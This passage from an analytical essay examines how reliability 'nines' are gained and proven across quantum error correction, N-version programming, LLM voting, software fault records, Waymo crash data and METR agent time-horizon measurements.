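Newer papers provide less evidence. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) cites a second experiment that ran a surface code below the threshold, but doesn't give its error rates. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026), simulated codes based on Hamming codes gained two to three nines per step when the physical error rate was 0.1%, about a tenth of the threshold. That is far more than Willow's third of a nine, but a simulation covers only the kinds of error its programmers thought to include.

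Google found an unexpected kind of error when it ran a simpler code for five and a half hours to see how far the trend would continue. Six times, a burst of errors hit about 30 neighboring qubits at once. These bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion per cycle, and the team didn't know what caused them.

An earlier chip's error rate could not fall below about one in a million because high-energy impacts caused a burst of errors roughly every ten seconds. Google credits a redesign of the chip's junctions with overcoming that problem. The better parts lowered the minimum error rate by a factor of 10,000, or four nines, which a larger error-correcting code alone could not have done.

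### When parts fail together

Bursts like these are common-cause failures, which limit the benefit of redundancy. Suppose two machines each fail at rate f, either one can do the whole job, and a share b of each machine's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The pair then fails at a rate of at least b × f, so adding the second machine can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of 1/b.

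For machines that fail 0.1% of the time:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Failure rate of the pair | Nines added by the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.0011% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.3 |

Adding more copies does not prevent the failures that all the copies share. Shared failures also reduce how much a redundant system gains from better parts. If two machines share 10% of their failures, making each one ten times as reliable adds only about one nine to the pair, instead of the two it would add if they failed independently.

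Duplication works well against worn-out hardware, because separate machines wear out at different times, but not against design faults, which every copy has. Such faults made AT&T's spare processors useless in its 1990 outage and Google's standby generator controller useless in London.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

N-version programming is meant to guard against shared design faults. Several people write the same program separately, and the system takes a vote among the versions' outputs. The method assumes that people who work separately will make different mistakes.

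In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 test cases, then ran on a million more.

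Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson's tables can also be used to calculate how much voting would have helped. In a randomly chosen trio, two or more programs would have been wrong in about 37 tests per million, compared with 702 failures per million for an average single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, or 1.3 nines. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been 640-fold, or 2.8 nines.

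Voting helped, but it achieved less than half of the expected gain in nines and took three times the programming work. Any one of the six perfect programs would have been more reliable alone than the vote, but nobody could have identified those six from the 200 acceptance tests.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Every shared fault they had analyzed by then involved programs from both universities, so differences in teaching hadn't prevented these faults.

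Knight and Leveson's study was a single experiment with small programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that the method might be less reliable than theory predicts, and left open whether it could still be worth using.

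The effort required used to limit N-version programming, since five versions take about five times as much work as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models can write programs with little human effort. This makes voting among versions more practical, but their mistakes can still be correlated.

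### A million steps without an error

Repeated calls to the same language model are an even cheaper form of redundancy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

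GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so a run of about a million moves without voting would have contained about a thousand mistakes. For each move, the researchers collected at least three answers and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every alternative.

If a call is right with probability p, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, the chance of accepting that answer is

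1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

where k is the required lead. The table applies this formula to a 95% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

| Errors per call | Lead needed | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 |

A better model needs fewer votes, and each extra vote of required lead reduces its error rate by a larger factor. At one error per thousand calls, raising the lead from three votes to four would add three nines to the reliability of each move, enough for a puzzle a thousand times as long, while using a third more calls. If the errors are independent, this is about the smallest increase in work per added nine anywhere in these records.

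The setup made independence and voting unusually easy to achieve:

- Each call chose one move and reported the resulting position. It received the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy, so it never had to plan.
- Every move had one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches.
- The system discarded malformed answers and those longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), because a model that rambled or broke the format had often become confused.

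According to the researchers' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two calls would rarely give exactly the same series.

Some errors were correlated even here. If the errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the entire puzzle. The researchers found many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed much of the excess, but one move still took 18 votes. The published wrong answers for that move show that the model had read one of the stacks from the wrong end.

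Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model could carry out a plan without making a mistake, and they leave open how many important tasks can be divided into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment, they had models break up multiplication problems themselves. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

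### Different models, similar mistakes

The evidence so far is discouraging on whether using models from different companies is safer than asking one model repeatedly. The idea resembles having different programmers write separate versions of a program instead of running copies of one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

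At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If someone could always tell which model was right, the group would have 1.8 nines, compared with 1.0 for the best model and 0.8 for the vote. But voting doesn't identify which model is right, and adding weaker models gave their shared errors more weight.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. If that continues, voting will add less as models improve, whereas the formula for independent errors predicts that it will add more.

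Part of the correlation in errors comes from bad tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, in some cases because the question was flawed. As with the faulty Switchboard transcripts, some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers.

In the Hanoi test, GPT-4.1 mini could do each move and made occasional errors, so another call usually gave the right answer. The legal test differs because a model that has learned the wrong rule of Colombian law will probably repeat it on the next call. If other models have learned the same wrong rule, their votes only make the mistake look more certain.

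## Why rare faults make later nines harder to find and to prove

A fault in a program stays in every copy until someone finds and corrects it. How hard that is depends on how often the fault causes failures, which can vary enormously between faults.

### A few faults cause most failures

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of nine of the company's most widely used software products. He examined every failure report over several years and traced each failure to its origin. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his results, and the table gives the averages for all nine products.

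| Years of use per failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |

The two most troublesome groups contained 1.4% of the faults but caused 53.7% of the failures. The two least troublesome contained 61.6% of the faults but caused 2.9% of the failures, so fixing one of those faults made almost no difference to a typical customer. The pattern barely varied among the nine products, which included an operating system and a database.

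Adams also found that most failures resulted from attempts to fix earlier ones. He concluded that once a product had been in use for long enough, a typical customer was better off waiting for a problem to occur than installing every fix.

### More fixes, and longer waits for each

If IBM had successfully corrected each fault the first time it caused a failure, Adams's averages would give the following timetable, with use added up across all customers.

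| Reliability gained | Total use needed | Faults fixed by then |
|---|---|---|
| One nine | 140 years | 23% |
| Two nines | 2,400 years | 73% |
| Three nines | 10,500 years | 96% |

The second nine takes about twice as many fixes as the first, and by the time it arrives, customers have used the software 17 times as much as they had when the first arrived. The third nine looks easier than it should because the table includes no faults rarer than one failure in 5,000 years. If such faults exist, the third nine will take longer.

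In Adams's data, rarer faults are more numerous, so each nine takes more fixes than the last. Grouped into tenfold bands of rarity, from the most frequent to the rarest, the faults divide into 1.4%, 7.7%, 29.3% and 61.6% of the total. If every band contained equally many faults, each nine would take the same number of fixes. For example, if 20 faults each caused a failure once a year, 20 once in ten years, 20 once in a century, and so on, fixing the first 20 would cut the failure rate tenfold, and so would fixing the next 20.

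In some programs, the number of fixes needed per nine is closer to constant. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, analyzes an experiment on six programs. One program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, at a fitted rate of about 1.6 fixes per nine. The other five needed between 0.6 and 4.2 fixes per nine. *Software reliability*, a report on repeated test runs, describes the same nearly steady decline on a logarithmic scale.

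Later bugs take far longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extended the first program's trend to the reliability a life-critical system needs and found that reaching it would take 23 bug fixes. At ten inputs a second, the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a record from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose 3.65-fold, while total testing time rose 11.7-fold. At that rate, adding a nine takes about 160 fixes and an 80-fold increase in total testing time. The number of fixes per nine was fairly steady, at about 170 in the first part of the record and 150 in the second, so each nine takes roughly as many fixes as the last but far more hours of testing.

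Testers can find the frequent faults sooner by choosing tests that match how customers use the program. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that such tests are 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as tests meant to cover every path through the code. Cobb and Mills were promoting a development method that relies on usage tests. The advantage should shrink once the frequent faults are gone.

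### The rule of three

Showing that a system has reached a given reliability is a separate job from getting it there. If a system fails on a share p of independent trials, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the run has to be long enough that a system failing at rate p would complete it only 5% of the time:

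e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

This is the rule of three. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Each nine takes ten times as many trials to prove as the one before, however easy it was to add. A system that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. If the test requires 300 trials without a failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 95% chance of failing it, and a system with a rate of 0.1%, one nine better, still has a 26% chance.

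If engineers then change the program to fix the failure, they can't just continue the count, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

### Where testing runs out

The most often quoted safety requirement for airliner systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule of three, proving that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years.

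Butler and Finelli make a similar calculation for a system allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. If they tested one copy, they would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years. They argue that voting among separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

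Littlewood and Strigini ask how much a perfect test record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the system. If it has run for T hours without failing, they calculate its chance of running for another t hours as

T / (T + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. It must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

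Neither paper rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell's telephone exchanges reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until the outage of January 1990. But engineers learned this from the service records of many exchanges, long after they had to decide whether to install the first one.

### Evidence besides testing

One reply is that nobody starts with no opinion. A company may have built similar systems with the same methods, and all of them may have worked. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier projects met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

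Another approach is to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Cobb and Mills, who favor checking programs by logical argument, cite an IBM typewriter with 63,000 lines of software. Its programmers used such arguments along with inspections, and after more than six years and millions of users, nobody had reported a software failure. That record is impressive, though users may not report every malfunction.

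Proof also has limits, because people and proof-checking programs make mistakes. Even a correct proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that proof tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

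They also acknowledged that cheaper computers had made far more simulated testing possible. The main doubt then is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, and a newer British reactor design required no more than one in a billion.

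A third option is staged release, in which a company puts a system into limited use before anyone can show it meets the final target. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems could have looser requirements early in service, but they insist that this is a political and social decision about how much risk to accept, and that engineers shouldn't stretch the technical evidence to avoid it.

### How safe are self-driving cars?

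Self-driving cars suit staged release because a company can start with a few cars in one city and add more as evidence accumulates. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. That figure is the rule of three applied to the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

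Waymo, whose robotaxi service Karpathy tried in its early days, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in June, so its total probably passed 275 million in early July. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. The last column is calculated.

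| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's lead in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 1.2 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 0.74 |

The first row has the largest reduction but the least evidence. The reduction implies about three crashes, compared with the 50 expected of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 82% to 99%.

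In a comment published by Waymo, Carol Flannagan, a transportation researcher at the University of Michigan, said the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons of crash rates. She thought the similar results across cities strengthened Waymo's conclusions. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review, but also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

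The comparison with human drivers depends on some judgment too. Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two rows this way. The human figures also include impaired drivers, so they don't show how a robotaxi compares with a sober, attentive person.

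Even after all these miles, the death rate remains uncertain. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so its totals don't show how many of the roughly three worst crashes were fatal. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, so equally dangerous cars would have about a 9% chance of killing nobody. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

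Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but not necessarily in the same proportion, because Waymo's remaining crashes are a different mix. Waymo would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death to show directly that its cars kill a tenth as often as human drivers do, which would take about 13 years at 4 million miles a week.

### Does every nine take equal work on the road?

Waymo's lead over human drivers has grown slowly in the figures it publishes. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. After 220.6 million miles, the reductions were 93% and 84%. Each improved by less than a tenth of a nine while total mileage nearly quadrupled.

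This understates recent progress, because the later totals include the earlier miles and Waymo had expanded to harder places, such as airports. The gain looks larger for airbag crashes. An example on Waymo's data page shows a 71% reduction at 71.1 million miles, compared with 82% now, which would be an improvement of 0.2 nines. But Waymo may have changed how it counts these crashes.

The crashes that remain may also be harder to prevent. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now front-to-rear collisions, which Waymo has only 48% less often than human drivers do. If Waymo eliminated every other kind of injury crash, it would add just a third of a nine. In some of these front-to-rear collisions, another driver may have run into the back of a Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

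Waymo's safety data don't include the engineering work behind each improvement, so they can't confirm Karpathy's claim that every nine takes a constant amount of work. Karpathy also mentioned in the same interview that staff in remote centers help the cars, though he said he didn't know the details. Some of the work of adding a nine may therefore fall to these staff instead of the engineers.

The claim is most believable if "work" means fixing faults, since Littlewood and Strigini's test record also shows a fairly constant number of fixes per nine. "Work" can't include the driving needed to prove each nine, because that grows tenfold each time. A fast-growing fleet can still add nines at a steady rate in calendar time, as on Duane's curve.

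## What the record suggests for AI agents

Waymo can count crashes per mile, but an AI agent's jobs range from looking up a fact to programming for days, and it fails far more often on the long ones. A single failure rate for all of them would depend mostly on which jobs people chose to include.

METR, a research nonprofit, instead measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, however long the agent takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour.

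METR's current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR typically collects about four human attempts at each task and averages the times of the successful ones. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it couldn't get valid times. Each agent tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time.

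METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. But a 50% success rate is only 0.3 nines. To convert these doublings into years per nine, we need to know how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

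### An agent's half-life

Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and the horizon at any other success rate p is

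horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The table applies the formula. Its last two columns show how long the stricter horizon would take to reach a given length after the 50% horizon reaches it.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
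| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |
| 99.99% | 1/6,931 | 89 months | 51 months |

Beyond 99%, the horizon shrinks tenfold with each additional nine of reliability. So when the 50% horizon grows tenfold, an agent's failure rate on a task of fixed length falls about tenfold, which adds a nine. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the slower doubling rate and about 13 months at the faster one.

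Among the older systems, only soldering teams improved that quickly, adding a nine in a year or less at first and then one about every 27 months. Airlines took about 30 years per nine, the Postal Service's address readers 9 or 10 years, and Motorola as a whole 3.5 to 5 years. But the airline rate is based on actual deaths, whereas the pace for agents comes from a formula, and METR has published horizons only for success rates up to 80%.

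### Where the formula fails

Ord's formula fit the best agent in METR's first results reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter as long. The formula predicts about a third, which is within the margin of error.

The assumption of a constant hazard rate fit Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. With a constant hazard rate, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

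By then Ord had changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower k means the hazard seems to fall as the task goes on. Every agent had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a lower k does better on tasks much longer than that horizon but worse on short ones.

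Here is what the two curves predict for an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Curve with k = 0.6 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds | |

Even the second curve doesn't explain the 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents. He suspected there was too little data on any single model.

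A lower k also slows the pace. When failures are rare, the failure rate on a task of length t is roughly proportional to (t / 50% horizon)^k, so the time per nine is the constant-hazard figure divided by k. At k = 0.6, it rises from 13 months to 22, or from 23 to 39. This assumes that k stays constant as agents improve. Ord reports that it has so far, and METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost identical rates, every 212 and 213 days, supports this.

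Nobody knows which curve holds at 99% reliability. The S-shaped curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR has 228 tasks of all lengths, but by the rule of three, showing that an agent is at least 99% reliable at one length would take about 300 different tasks of that length, all completed without a failure.

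### Long tasks and flat stretches

Newer agents have nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error. Those margins have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they widen as an agent completes more of the tasks. METR added Claude Mythos in May 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

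Equal jumps in the horizon may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent can therefore improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to follow a straight line for longer tasks.

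Horizons also differ by type of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If both horizons double at the same rate, screen-based work is only about five to seven doublings behind. It would add nines at the same pace as software work but reach each one two to four years later.

### Hard tasks or tired agents

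A falling success curve could mean either that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task or that some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is ten hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, that rate would imply that it completes 7% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 29%, almost all from the easier half. Someone who saw only the average success rates would conclude that the agent became more reliable the longer it worked on a task.

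*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations but that repeated runs can help. If the hazard within each task is constant, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one four times as long, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis in which Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

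Repeated runs of the same task therefore have the same outcome more often than a constant hazard predicts. As tasks get longer, an agent seems to go fairly abruptly from succeeding on nearly every run of a task to failing on nearly every run. Zhao suggests that mistakes may compound within a task, or that tasks that take people longer may become disproportionately hard for the agent. METR's data can't separate these explanations because METR never tests the same task at several lengths.

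The result is tentative. Zhao's preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The effect appeared for all five leading models in METR's older data, but for none of the ten in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement with a simpler method. An agent's runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each run had depended only on the agent and the task's length. Running an agent again is therefore less likely to add nines. But a company with a fixed set of routine jobs can test an agent on them and give it only the ones it completes every time.

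### The same task five times

An agent can still fail a task it completed the day before. When τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, appeared in 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of its tasks on a single try but only about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, it would have completed only 2% on all eight, so again the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. But more than half of the tasks it completed in an average run were ones it failed in at least one other run.

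*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of this problem. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, but results still varied because of factors such as rounding errors and server load.

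They scored outcome consistency from 0 to 1. An agent that succeeds on a share s of its runs at a task gets a score of (2s − 1)² for that task.

| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents could handle reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether they could predict their own errors. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but the combined reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to attempt a task.

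Part of this lag comes from how consistency is measured. An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. If it improves until it succeeds about half the time, its score drops almost to zero, and it has to become nearly perfect to regain the lost points. A customer would still prefer the agent that succeeds half the time. The combined score also averages several different scales, so we can't convert it into nines or use it to calculate how quickly agents are adding them.

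The other findings don't have this problem. Many models still did worse on requests reworded without a change in meaning, although they handled broken tools well. Recent models estimated their overall success rate more realistically, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the newest got worse. A mail-sorting machine gains nines by rejecting the letters it is likely to misread, and an agent can do the same only if it can identify the tasks it is likely to fail and hand them to a person.

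### Reasons to expect faster progress

Software has some large advantages over airliners and operating rooms. A company can run an agent on the same task thousands of times in a night, without waiting for a crash or putting a patient at risk. A fix also reaches every copy of the agent, as fixes did in Bell's exchanges. If agents follow a Duane curve with a slope of 0.5 and their accumulated use grows tenfold a year, they will add a nine every two years. Nobody seems to have measured the slope for agents.

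Developers may not have tried very hard yet either. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, notes that calibration and safety improved noticeably but consistency did not, and suggests that developers haven't been training for it.

Programs can check some kinds of work instantly. An O'Reilly Radar article describes one example, a system in which a language model plays hands of blackjack according to written strategies. Over eight versions, the share of hands that passed every check rose from 31% to 94%.

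| Change | Hands that passed | Nines added |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler data, no split hands | 31% to 37% | 0.04 |
| Model writes out its arithmetic | 37% to 48% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary code replaces a model that checked strategy | 48% to 79% | 0.39 |
| Fixed format for the dealer's turn | 79% to 81% | 0.04 |
| Explanation of a counterintuitive rule | 81% to 84% | 0.07 |
| Different language model | 84% to 94% | 0.43 |

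The whole effort added just over one nine. The article treats the new checker as the biggest improvement, but the change of model added slightly more when measured in nines. The new checker recovered more than 150 hands that the old one, which was wrong 73% of the time, had wrongly rejected, but it didn't make the model play any better. So more than a third of the gain came from better scoring, as happened when researchers corrected the Switchboard transcripts. The article repeats Karpathy's rule that each nine takes about the same effort, but doesn't record how long any of the changes took.

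### Reasons to expect slower progress

The pace of one nine every 13 to 23 months applies to tasks of fixed length, but people give better agents longer tasks. If the tasks grow as fast as the horizon, the failure rate never falls. If the horizon doubles every four months and the typical task doubles in length every eight, adding a nine takes 27 months instead of 13. Chip makers similarly used cleaner factories to build bigger chips, and their share of bad chips fell only tenfold, or one nine, in 48 years.

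New models can also bring new faults, much as a chip maker's yield drops when it starts making a new generation of chips. A company that has tuned its instructions to one model may have to retest them all on the next, since models differ in how they respond to wording.

Another problem is that many failures go unnoticed. A plane crash or an emergency reactor shutdown is hard to miss, but an agent's wrong answer often looks right. The blackjack system at first reported that 57% of hands had passed, when the true figure was 31%. Its checks were running, but a bug let almost every hand through whatever they found. The developer asked three AI systems to review the setup, and none found the bug. He noticed it only because the totals didn't add up.

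Flawed tests make this worse. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. A test with that many errors can't measure even the first nine. Removing the flawed tasks raised most agents' accuracy and made their confidence look more justified, but it didn't reliably raise their consistency, so bad answer keys don't explain why agents are inconsistent.

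METR's tasks are also easier to learn than much ordinary work. Ord notes that a program can score all of them, which suits the trial-and-error training that developers now use. The tasks don't involve working with other agents and place few limits on resources. Agents may improve more slowly at jobs that differ in these ways.

### A decade or a few years

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents were about a decade away from being able to work like an employee or an intern. He called this an intuition, formed over some 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed or fail. His main reasons were abilities that agents lacked, such as remembering what people taught them and using a computer well. He added that mistakes in serious software can do as much harm as mistakes on the road, because one error might expose millions of people's personal data.

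Karpathy's forecast doesn't depend on nines being added slowly. His rough figure for Tesla is one nine every 20 to 30 months, which adds up to four to six nines in a decade. Ord's formula with a seven-month doubling time gives about five. Karpathy also granted that software is far easier to change than anything physical, so he expected companies to adopt it faster.

The case for a faster timetable rests on METR's trend. The table shows when an agent would complete 99% of one-hour software tasks if the best agent had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and horizons keep doubling. The last row uses k = 0.48, which matches the gap between Opus 4.5's two measured horizons.

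| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 69 hours | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| k = 0.6 | 1,160 hours | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| k = 0.48 | 7,000 hours | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |

The choice of curve matters more than the doubling time. The last row is also hard to believe. In it, an agent completes half of all projects that take 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work, but still fails one in a hundred jobs that take an hour. Developers would probably fix the short jobs some other way first, such as by having ordinary code check the results.

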